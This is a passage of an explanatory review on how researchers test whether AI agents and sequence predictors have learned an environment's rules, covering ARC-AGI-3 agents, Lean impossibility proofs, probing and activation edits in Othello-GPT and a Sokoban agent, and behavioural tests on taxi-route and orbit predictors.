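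The merged rule also supports conclusions about sequences nobody has tried. If buttons only rearrange tiles, they can't change the number of tiles of each colour. A level that needs a yellow tile therefore becomes impossible if someone recolours the only yellow one, and the system proved this in Lean.

With Claude Opus 5, the system scored 99.9 on the public games in 7,448 scored actions, compared with 17,135 for people. The comparison overstates the system's efficiency, because in 22 of the 25 games it practiced on the same game before the scored run, and the people did not. Including practice, the system took 24,604 actions.

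Testing the rules after all revision has stopped gives better evidence of what the system had learned. Pan and colleagues did this using random play that produced screens the system had never seen. They also altered the tile layout of lp85, which left its rules intact, and changed the rules of ft09 by altering the effect of a click.

| Test | Transitions | Accepted by the frozen rules |
|---|---|---|
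| lp85, original levels | 2,073 | 100% |
| lp85, altered layouts | 4,160 | 100% |
| ft09, original levels | 2,026 | 100% |
| ft09, altered effect of a click | 4,031 | 0% |

The rules accept a transition if none of them labels it false, so a program with no rules would accept everything. A program that had only memorised the record could reject everything new. The rules accepted all the valid transitions and rejected all the altered ones, which excludes both explanations. The lp85 rules also predicted the next tile layout correctly in all 4,160 cases with an altered layout. However, the alteration to ft09 was easy to detect, because a click changed 110 or 146 cells instead of 38.

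In a third game, ls20, merging the checks raised the share of valid new transitions they accepted from 67%–70% to more than 99%. The original checks deducted energy for walking into a wall only on the two levels where the agent had walked into one, while the merged rule deducted it on every level, as the game does.

### Proving that a level cannot be won

Pan and colleagues also tested whether agents could recognise an impossible task. In the game sc25, a block moves around and casts spells to reach an exit before its budget runs out, and collecting fuel restores ten units. The researchers rearranged two levels and set the budgets at 18 and 35 units. An exhaustive search of the game had shown that winning took at least 19 and 36 units respectively, so each budget was one unit too small to win.

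Three agents each played every level in three separate runs: the Algebraic World Model running on Claude Opus 5.5, Opus 5.5 with ordinary coding tools, and GPT-6 Astra with ordinary coding tools. Each run allowed up to eight attempts, and after each attempt the agent had to say whether the level could be won and why. The last two columns show in how many runs the agent gave the correct minimum cost, before and after Pan and colleagues told agents with a wrong answer that a lower-cost win existed.

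| Agent | Claimed impossibility | Proved it in Lean | Correct cost before feedback | Correct cost after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic World Model | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

Both levels were impossible, so an agent that always said "impossible" would have been right every time. The minimum cost is much harder to guess. Comparing the proofs is less fair because only the Algebraic World Model had instructions to write them. The sample is also small. If the five correct costs had been distributed at random among the 12 runs with Opus 5.5, the Algebraic World Model's six runs would have included at least four of them about 12% of the time.

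Two of the six proofs gave the wrong number of actions even though every step was valid. A proof shows what follows from the rules in the program, which may differ from the game's rules. Suppose the corridor program wrongly required two pulls to open the door. An agent could then prove that no win takes fewer than eleven actions, although ten are enough in the real corridor.

On the first sc25 level, one run missed that the block can collect fuel by growing onto it. Without that rule, its model excluded the best route, so the proof gave a minimum of 20 instead of 19. On the second level, terrain blocked a shot, but the agent attributed the failure to the spell's limited range. Both explanations fit the failed shot, and the wrong one led to a minimum of 47 instead of 36.

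After the feedback, the agent in each run had up to four more attempts. It tested its rules in the game, found the errors and wrote new proofs with the correct costs. One proof gave 37 because it counted one unit for the winning move, which should count as zero, but Pan and colleagues accepted this. GPT-6 Astra also corrected both of its wrong costs without writing a proof, so the feedback could help an agent that had no formal model.

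Lean cannot find this kind of error by itself because it has no access to the game. When Pan and colleagues planted 18 wrong rules in programs, their Lean procedure detected none of them, though it caught all 12 invalid proofs. But a proof does narrow the search. On the first level, Opus 5.5 found a transition that exposed a planted error in 16 of 42 runs. When also given a list of the rules that the proof relied on, it succeeded in 29. Telling it exactly which rule was wrong raised this only to 30.

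A correct cost did not guarantee correct rules either. Pan and colleagues later checked the six final proofs against the game's real transitions and could extend five of them to the game itself. The sixth came from a run that had given the correct cost, 19, but whose program let the block collect fuel where the game does not and omitted a refund elsewhere.

### Accuracy and good play come apart

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) constructs a case in which an almost perfect program loses. The game is a small variant of chess with an added rule that if neither side has won after 100 moves, the side with more pieces wins. This rule decides about 2.5% of games between random players but around half of those between competent ones.

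If a rule decides a fraction r of random games, the probability that it decides none of N sampled games is

P(miss) = (1 − r)ᴺ

With r at 2.53%, a sample of 40 games has a 36% chance of containing no case where the rule applies, and a sample of 200 has a 0.6% chance. Without such a case, programs with and without the rule make identical predictions about every recorded transition, so the data can't favour the correct program.

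Aguilar Martín compared a planner that used the true game with one that used a program lacking one of the game's rules. The incomplete program could pass the replay check with 100% accuracy, and it was right about at least 98% of the states its planner visited. But its planner scored 40.4% against the planner that used the true game, while that planner scored 49.5% against a copy of itself. The results come from 4,800 games, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

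A language model given the incomplete rules wrote 20 programs, and nine passed the check. Each of the nine was checked on a sample with no game decided by the missing rule. Showing the models examples of that rule, even 54 real ones, did not help them find it, but they coded it correctly once the written rules included it. They seem to have translated the rulebook into code instead of looking for what it left out. The models belonged to the GPT-5.4 generation, and agents that write programs for ARC-AGI-3 have since inferred many rules without any rulebook.

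In Tycho, more accurate programs did not lead to better play. Lehmann and colleagues compared several ways of using a program, with Claude Opus 4.8 playing all 25 public games. In one version, the agent could ask a second agent to build or repair the program. In another, the harness triggered a repair whenever the program failed a check. Automatic repair produced programs that matched the record much more closely, but it scored 83.07, compared with 88.49 when the agent decided when to ask for help. Each version was run only once, so some of this gap may be due to chance. Still, a program can reproduce every movement and encode the wrong goal, and repairing details that don't affect the next move uses up effort.

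Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested whether agents need to maintain a program at all by comparing four agents. The first kept only a written description of each game. The second also had to maintain a program, the third also had to simplify its program regularly, and the fourth also had to check its program against the record. The table shows their scores on the 25 public games at different reasoning settings.

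| Model and setting | Description only | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.3 | not tested | not tested | 99.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 96.0 | not tested | not tested | 98.8 |

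The agent that checked its program scored highest at every setting, though sometimes by less than two points. It also used roughly two to three times the computing resources of the agent with only a written description. Maintaining an unchecked program lowered the score at three of the four settings tested. At the maximum setting, GPT-5.6 Sol completed every level with only a written description, in 41% fewer actions than people needed.

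The result means that an agent without a program may understand the rules as well as one that has written them in code. It does not show that code is useless, because the agent with only a description could still write short scripts and throw them away. Each version also played each game only once, and the games were public before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Noise, hidden state and who holds the knowledge

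ARC-AGI-3 suits this method unusually well. The games are deterministic, the screen has a limited number of coloured cells, and the harness can record everything the agent sees, so a single wrong prediction shows that a program is wrong.

If the corridor's lever worked only some of the time, a failed pull would refute only a program in which it always works. The evaluator would have to compare how probable the observed results are under each program. Suppose the lever opens the door on 19 of 20 pulls, each starting with the door closed. That result is only about 6.5 times as probable under a program in which the lever works 95% of the time as under one in which it works 80% of the time.

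If a game has hidden state, such as a counter the player cannot see, two identical screens can lead to different outcomes, and a program that reads only the current screen must get one of them wrong. Tycho's programs can carry such information forward from earlier actions, but Twin's programs predict from a single screen. On one level of sc25, Twin's agent lost 647 of its 701 actions to a hidden countdown. Twin scored 32.7 on that game, while the same language model scored 44.8 without Twin.

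Even a long record may fail to expose a mistake about hidden information. Aguilar Martín built a game in which a program had to infer what the player couldn't see. A faulty program matched all 2,000 random games in a check, but its planner then lost every game. Replacing one of the random games with a game played by a competent player exposed the fault.

A program can also contain information that the language model no longer has. In one room of MazeBench, a large exploration game, Schema's agent learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, the agent used this rule to plan a 38-action route through a new ice maze, and every step matched the program's prediction. This is strong evidence that the agent and its program together had learned the rule. But the harness had compacted the model's context at least 20 times in between, so the rule may have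 remained only in the program. An evaluator could check by removing the program and asking the model how ice works.

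## Looking for the rules inside the network

If an evaluator removed the program and asked the model how ice works, the answer would be one more sample of the agent's behaviour. Behavioural tests cover a finite number of situations, and two agents that act alike in all of them may still work differently. Researchers can also look for such differences inside the network.

### A machine that looks everything up

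The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined a machine that can hold a typed conversation for an hour. People can type only so much in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies are sensible. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line from that conversation. After each new sentence from the person, it repeats the search using everything typed so far. Its replies would be as sensible as a person's, but Block thought it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had done all the thinking. He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on what produces it.

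This matters less to an evaluator who only wants to predict what an agent will do. If the table holds the right response to every situation, the agent will always act correctly. A learning agent is unlikely to have such a table, because it can store responses only to situations it has encountered. If it succeeds in many new situations that the evaluator drew at random after training, stored responses are a poor explanation for its success. The right behavioural test may therefore be enough to predict what the agent will do.

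Choosing the right test is difficult. The lever corridor has only 12 states in which the agent can act (six cells, each with the door open or closed), so an agent can win from all of them by following a table of 12 actions. It would pass any number of tests with random starts but fail if the lever moved, and an evaluator who never thought of moving the lever would miss this. Looking inside the network might reveal such a weakness. After a failure, it might also show whether the agent lacked the information or had it and didn't use it.

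### Training a probe

The usual tool is a probe, which learns to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations, the numbers its units produce as they process an input. A linear probe computes

p = softmax(Wx + b)

where x is the list of activations at one layer. Each row of W holds the weights for one possible answer, b adds a constant to each answer's score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

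To train a probe that reads whether the corridor's door is open, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the trained agent through many situations and record the activations at one layer.
2. Label each recording "open" or "closed".
3. Adjust W and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, without changing the agent's network.
4. Measure the probe's accuracy on recordings left out of step 3.

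Accuracy can mislead when one answer is much more common than the others, as it does for predicted game frames in which most cells stay the same. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) used the F1 score instead when probing for valid actions, because invalid actions often made up over 90% of the labels. The F1 score is low if a probe misses many valid actions or labels many invalid ones as valid.

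### Information that the network does not use

An accurate probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but the network may not use that information. If the agent can see the door, a probe could probably read the door's state as accurately from the cue follower's activations as from the rule learner's, so the result would have a likelihood ratio close to 1.

The probe may also have learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this using ELMo, a network trained on text. Their probes had to read each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations. In the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept wherever it appeared. Nothing about grammar helps with these labels, so a probe has to memorise them. They defined

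selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random labels

| Probe | Part of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does nearly as well on random labels. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about what ELMo represents.

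Selectivity also depends on the activations. Linear probes were slightly more accurate but less selective on ELMo's first layer than on its second, perhaps because words are easier to identify from the first layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain nothing that helps with random labels. Its probe scored 74.5% on random labels. By that measure it would be the least selective probe tested, but other experiments in the paper suggested the opposite.

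Control tasks work badly in very small environments. A linear probe could probably memorise random labels for the corridor's 12 states from a few dozen activations, so its selectivity would be near zero whatever the agent had learned.

Even a highly selective probe can't show that the network uses the information the probe finds. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studied networks that process nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply the brackets were nested, a measure of distance within the nesting, and which open bracket had to close next. Removing the activations that encoded depth and distance barely affected performance, but blocking the network's connection to the bracket that had to close next ruined it. The comparison is slightly uneven, because one test removed activations and the other cut a connection, but it still shows that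 decodability alone is weak evidence of use.

Researchers test whether a network uses some information by editing its activations and checking whether its behaviour changes as expected. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that the edit should leave unrelated information intact and have a different effect from a random edit.

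An agent can use a fact about the current state without using a rule. Suppose a researcher edits the activations of an agent in cell 4 so that the probe indicates an open door, and the agent walks right instead of left. The agent is using the door's state, but so would an agent that followed the table of 12 actions, which has separate entries for open and closed doors. The evidence for a rule would be stronger if the researcher edited the activations to represent a situation the agent had never met, such as a lever in cell 2, and the agent took the action that the rule implies there.

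### The board inside Othello-GPT

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) ran this kind of experiment on a small language model called Othello-GPT. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A legal move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only the names of the squares where players had moved, not the board or the rules.

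The network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, not much better than the 27% for a network with random weights. Probes with a hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%. On the random network, their error was never below 25%, so the hidden layer alone could not explain the improvement.

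Next, the researchers adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe classified one disc as a different colour. They compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting both illegal predictions and missing legal moves as errors. Half of the 2,000 test boards could not occur in a legal game.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a simpler code in the same network. It represents discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. A black disc therefore changes from "mine" to "yours" after every turn, which explains why a linear probe for black and white did badly. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" were up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board by adding one vector to the activations at each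 layer:

x′ = x + αv

Here v is the probe's direction for the new state of the square and α sets the size of the edit.

| Edit | Average errors without the edit | Average errors with it |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, reachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, unreachable boards (Li and colleagues) | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.72 | 0.10 |
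| Remove a disc by adding a vector (Nanda and colleagues) | 2.73 | 0.02 |

These edits show that the network uses the board to choose its moves. The results on unreachable boards are also evidence that it applies something like the rule for legal moves, because it could not have stored what to do on a board that never occurs.

However, the network also has ways to find legal moves without the complete board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough by then, since an empty square is more likely to be a legal move as the board fills up. Editing the network's internal board still worked late in the game, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the network may combine several methods.

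### Many local rules

The rule for trapping discs is the same everywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT may not have learned it as a single rule. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from a 2024 training programme, describes many small rules that each cover a few squares. One is roughly "if someone plays A4 and neither B4 nor C4 is empty, count B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's". This rule gives the wrong result if B4 or C4 belongs to the player about to move, and later layers have to correct the mistake.

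The report also found 610 units that responded almost exclusively to particular arrangements of discs that make a move legal. Switching off such units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. This is evidence that the network uses these units, though each has only a small effect. The researchers' best guess was that the network relies on a collection of local rules, but they could not rule out that it also uses a compact algorithm.

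Readers of the report pointed out that a compact algorithm can look like a collection of local checks when all its steps run at once. A program that updates the board after each move may need 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. It therefore has to use a shortcut, and many local rules may be close to the best solution available.

The distinction still matters for testing, because a network that has learned a rule separately for each part of the board may apply it correctly in the centre but not in a corner. An average error rate could hide this, so an evaluator should check rare positions separately.

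Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, looked for evidence that did not depend on probes. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, then searched for a matrix that would map one network's activations onto another's. On the random games, the mapped activations had similarity scores of 73% to 97%. Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence of an internal board than the earlier probes.

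This comparison seems to me weaker evidence than the edits, because networks trained on the same games might share shortcuts as well as a representation of the board. The networks had trained on only 20,000 games, and their activations were similar even though 27% to 38% of their predicted moves on random games were illegal. With the full set of random games, every model made illegal predictions less than 0.1% of the time one move ahead, but between 2.8% and 6.2% of the time when it had to produce two moves in a row.

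### Plans inside a Sokoban player

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that has a goal, unlike Othello-GPT, which only predicts moves. The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes cannot be pulled, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

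Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". Each probe received only the 32 activations at that square and had 160 weights, so it had little capacity to compute a plan. The probes did much better than others that received the board directly. The decoded directions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, the decoded plan became more accurate.

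The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. To change the agent's plan, they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and the vector for a direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. They also tried vectors from probes with random weights.

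| Edited layer | Agent's own route | Random vectors | Route of a box | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits succeeded fairly often, perhaps because almost anything that disrupts the short route can send the agent along the only other route. But the trained vectors worked much better at every layer, so the agent uses the plan the probes detect.

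A plan for what the agent will do next is different from a rule about what its actions cause. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) came closer to finding the rules in another network with the same design. They found 59 channels (grids of activations laid out like the board) that hold planned movements. Erasing what these channels had stored from earlier steps cut the rate of solved levels by 57.6%. Doing the same to 37 randomly chosen planning channels cut it by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for 37 channels outside this group.

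The weights between the planning channels extend a route by one square in the direction of the move. Other signals stop the route at walls, and if it runs into an obstacle, the same weights carry a negative signal back along the route and erase it. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this mechanism as part of a learned transition model. When they multiplied these weights by 1.4, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

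This is good evidence that the network uses a rule, since the same weights represent the effect of a move wherever it happens. But the rule comes partly from the network's design. Unlike Othello-GPT, this kind of network applies the same weights to every square, so it did not have to learn that movement works the same way across the board.

The follow-up also found that editing the channels for the agent's own movement changed its next action to the intended one in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. The earlier probes had given weight to channels that merely correlated with the plan. A failed edit can therefore mean that the researcher changed the wrong activations.

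In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues found that the chess program Leela represents good future moves and relies on them in some positions.

### Language models that act

Results from 2026 show that a language model's activations often contain information that its actions do not reflect. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B in a maze where the agent has to collect a key to get through a locked door, much like the lever corridor. Before the model began to reason, probes could read with 100% accuracy whether it had the key and whether the door was open. This is weak evidence of understanding, because the prompt included the map and information about whether the agent had the key. More tellingly, the model sometimes reported correctly that a wall blocked its way and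 then walked into it.

After reasoning, the model's actions matched its decoded beliefs and preferences more closely, although the probes decoded the state less accurately. The model may have extracted what it needed for the decision and retained less of the other detail. When Okcu and colleagues inserted reasoning text from another decision, the model's action followed that text. Editing activations in the part of the network they tested had much less effect. An agent's knowledge of a rule may therefore depend on what it has just written, so a probe applied at a single moment could miss it.

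In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) probed three language models for the value of each possible move instead of the state of the maze. The mazes were small grids where the agent can see only the neighbouring cells. In 34% to 58% of situations, the probe identified the best move but the model ranked a worse one first. The reverse happened in less than 2%. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on the correct values for 1,200 maps and the models were not. But the probe also did well when the agent had to take a detour, so it was detecting more than the straight-line distance to the goal.

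Adding the probe's direction to the activations had only small, inconsistent effects on the models' choices. Luo and colleagues had more success with a direction based on how the activations changed when they blocked or opened a cell. As in Sokoban, the activations that are easiest to read may not be the ones that control behaviour.

Other experiments found that edits have uneven effects on language models. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), changing a model's decoded belief about its opponent moved its strategy in the intended direction in about 70% of trials of one type of game, a modest effect if a random change would do so half the time. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gave models sequences produced by a process with hidden states. A probe could read the correct beliefs about those states from the small model OLMo-2-1B, but even replacing the full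 set of activations at a layer failed to steer its predictions. The same method worked on another model in the study.

A probe can also succeed by picking up information the model uses for prediction, even if the model hasn't learned the hidden process. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) therefore checks whether activations contain more information about the hidden states than the model needs to predict the next symbol. For one process, information about the hidden states is equivalent to information about the next symbol, so no linear probe could tell them apart. An evaluator has to choose a process for which they differ.

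Few of these experiments look for a rule itself. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) comes closer. It used a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and found substantial information about whether an action had a direct or a delayed effect. But when an agent used the same model to choose experiments, only about 11% of the effects it recorded were correct. The agent did better when a separate step checked the evidence before each entry, so its errors came partly from how it stored results rather than from what the model could represent.

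Outside researchers need access to a model's weights to run such tests, and most of this work used models far weaker than those that completed ARC-AGI-3. Researchers also need to know what to look for. In Othello or a small maze, a program can label the true state at every step. A real software project has no such labels, and an agent working on it may represent it in terms that nobody has thought to probe.

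## Testing how a trained predictor extrapolates

An evaluator who cannot read a network's activations, or doesn't know what to look for in them, can still test a sequence predictor by examining its outputs. A sequence predictor is a network trained to continue sequences, such as lists of moves or positions. It can be right almost every time on familiar sequences without having learned the rules that produced them, so the evaluator checks how it continues unusual sequences or how it extrapolates from a few examples of a new task.

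### Histories that lead to the same state

Suppose a network trains on lists of actions taken in the lever corridor, and the lists include only actions that changed something. No list includes walking into the closed door or pulling the lever twice, so we should expect the network to treat such actions as illegal.

In cells 2 to 5, the legal next actions are left and right whether the door is open or closed. A network that tracked the agent's cell but not the state of the door would make no mistakes about the next action there. Its mistakes would appear only in longer continuations. From cell 2, "left, pull" is legal only if the door is closed, and five steps right are legal only if it is open.

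Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, built two tests on this idea:

- Compression uses two histories that lead to the same state, such as "left, left" and "left, left, left, right", which both end in cell 2 with the door closed. The network should allow the same continuations after both.
- Distinction uses two histories that lead to different states. The network should recognise the continuations that are legal after one history but not after the other.

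Networks give almost every continuation some probability, so the evaluator has to choose a threshold. Vafa and colleagues counted a continuation as allowed if the network gave each step a probability above 1%.

A simple game shows why checking only the next move is misleading. Players drop discs into seven columns, each holding up to 1,000. A predictor that always gives the seven columns equal probability uses no information about the board, but its moves are legal in more than 99% of states because columns are rarely full. On the distinction test, it identifies none of the continuations that distinguish one board from another.

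### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues then trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides. Each sequence listed the origin, the destination, and then the compass direction of every move. They trained one network on shortest routes, another on shortest routes calculated with randomly altered street lengths, and a third on random walks.

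The table shows their results. The distinction column gives the share of distinguishing continuations that each network recognised. The last four columns show how many routes were valid in the detour tests, where the researchers sometimes replaced the network's chosen move with a random legal one.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction | No detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
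|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | nearly 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | nearly 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | nearly 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The network trained on shortest routes also found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of places. Its training routes averaged about 40 moves. At that length, with a 1% chance of a detour at each move, only about a third of routes would include at least one detour. The drop from 99% to 69% therefore suggests that most routes with a detour went wrong.

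The researchers also drew the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the random-walk network. The map included streets with impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. As a control, they added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network was very far from recovering the street map.

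### Losing the way on a good map

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk network's activations and found a good map in them. They could read 99.6% of intersections from the activations with at least 90% accuracy. When they edited the activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, the network output the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 tests, compared with 8% for edits towards random intersections.

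The network failed because it lost track of the current intersection. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes, and on long routes far from the destination, the signal for the current intersection weakens and the signal for another can replace it. Such routes were rare in training, where rides typically started about nine moves from their destination, but the pairs of places used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart. These errors are systematic, so the control with random errors could not rule them out.

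The compression test was misleading for the same reason. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of histories, 94 of which had failed the test. In every pair, the activations after both histories identified the correct intersection, and the network made mistakes only during the continuation. When they moved the destination farther away without changing the histories, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. An evaluator can therefore learn more by repeating the test with short and long continuations, since a network that fails only on the long ones may still have learned the map.

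However, the two networks trained on shortest routes did have poor maps. Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read only 13% and 17% of intersections from their activations. The behavioural tests ranked the three networks sensibly but could not show whether a network lacked a map or used one unreliably.

Longer training may also help. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) gave a transformer six passes through the random-walk data instead of one. It scored 0.65 on compression, and 85% of its routes were valid with 75% detours. When they also trained a network to predict its own next internal state, the compression score rose to 0.71 and the share of valid routes to 95%.

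Passing a test shows only that the predictor succeeded on the histories the evaluator tried. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, searched for legal chess games that would lead a network to predict an illegal move. They found such games for all 24 of their networks, even though the best network predicted legal moves more than 99.7% of the time in ordinary tests.

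### The inductive bias probe

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) test what a network learns from a few examples of a new task. A small set of examples is consistent with many generalisations, and a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some over others. A network that has learned an environment's states should tend to generalise by state.

Unlike the probes that read activations, the inductive bias probe uses only the network's predictions, although the evaluator must be able to train the network further. The steps are:

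1. Postulate what the state is, such as the agent's cell and whether the door is open.
2. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, and make a small dataset of sequences with the labels of their states.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on the dataset, which means training it further to predict the labels.
4. Record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
5. Repeat with new random labels. Vafa and colleagues used 100 datasets of 100 examples.

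Two scores then summarise the predictions:

R-IB = E[1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[1(m(x) = m(x′)) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)]

Here φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to, and m(x) is the fine-tuned copy's prediction. The function 1(…) equals 1 if the two predictions match and 0 otherwise, and E averages over datasets and pairs of sequences. R-IB measures whether sequences leading to the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures whether sequences leading to different states get different predictions.

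Four histories from the corridor show how the scores work. The random labels for "cell 2, door closed" and "cell 2, door open" are c and o. Each copy was given two other labelled histories, one ending with a step left and the door closed, and the other with a step right and the door open. The last three columns show what copies of three networks would predict.

| History | Door | Generalises by state | By legal next actions | By last action |
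|---|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | closed | c | c | c |
| left, left, left, right | closed | c | c | o |
| left, left, left, pull, right | open | o | c | o |
| left, left, left, pull, right, right, left | open | o | c | c |
| **R-IB** | | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **D-IB** | | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

The network that generalises by state gets a D-IB of only 0.5 because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues therefore rescale their scores so that 1 is perfect. The evaluator needs both scores because a network that always made the same prediction would have a perfect R-IB, and one that guessed at random would do well on D-IB.

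### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to networks trained on Othello games. Their transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored 0.70 on R-IB and 0.62 on D-IB. An untrained transformer, fine-tuned on the same small datasets, scored 0.71 on R-IB and 0.84 on D-IB. Learning to predict moves had not made the network more likely to generalise by board.

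The network seemed instead to group boards by their legal next moves. For pairs of different boards, its D-IB was 0.46 if the boards had the same legal moves and 0.63 if they did not. The four other types of network showed the same pattern. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to reproduce the whole board, the networks' incorrect boards often still had the correct set of legal moves.

The transformer may still have learned other things about the board. After it was fine-tuned to say which player had more discs, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an untrained transformer. Edits to Othello-GPT's activations had also shown that a network of this kind can use an internal representation of the board to choose its moves. The taxi network, too, gives similar codes to intersections with the same legal moves, but it can tell almost all of them apart. Beckmann and colleagues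 found that this grouping makes illegal moves less likely, because when the network confuses two similar intersections, its next move is often still legal.

The training data may matter more than the game. In the earlier study, Vafa and colleagues found that an Othello network trained on random games did well on compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games did poorly. As with the taxi routes, random play exposed the network to many situations that skilled play avoids.

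### Orbits without Newton's law

The best-known use of the inductive bias probe concerns planets. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them with a law of gravitation that also applies to many other problems:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would also learn Newton's law of gravitation, F = Gm₁m₂/r², where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, each written as a sequence of positions. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, so they accounted for almost all the variation in the planets' positions.

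To probe the network, the researchers fine-tuned copies of it on 100 small datasets, each based on a simple function of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. The researchers also gave the network 1% of the true forces in our solar system, and it predicted the rest badly.

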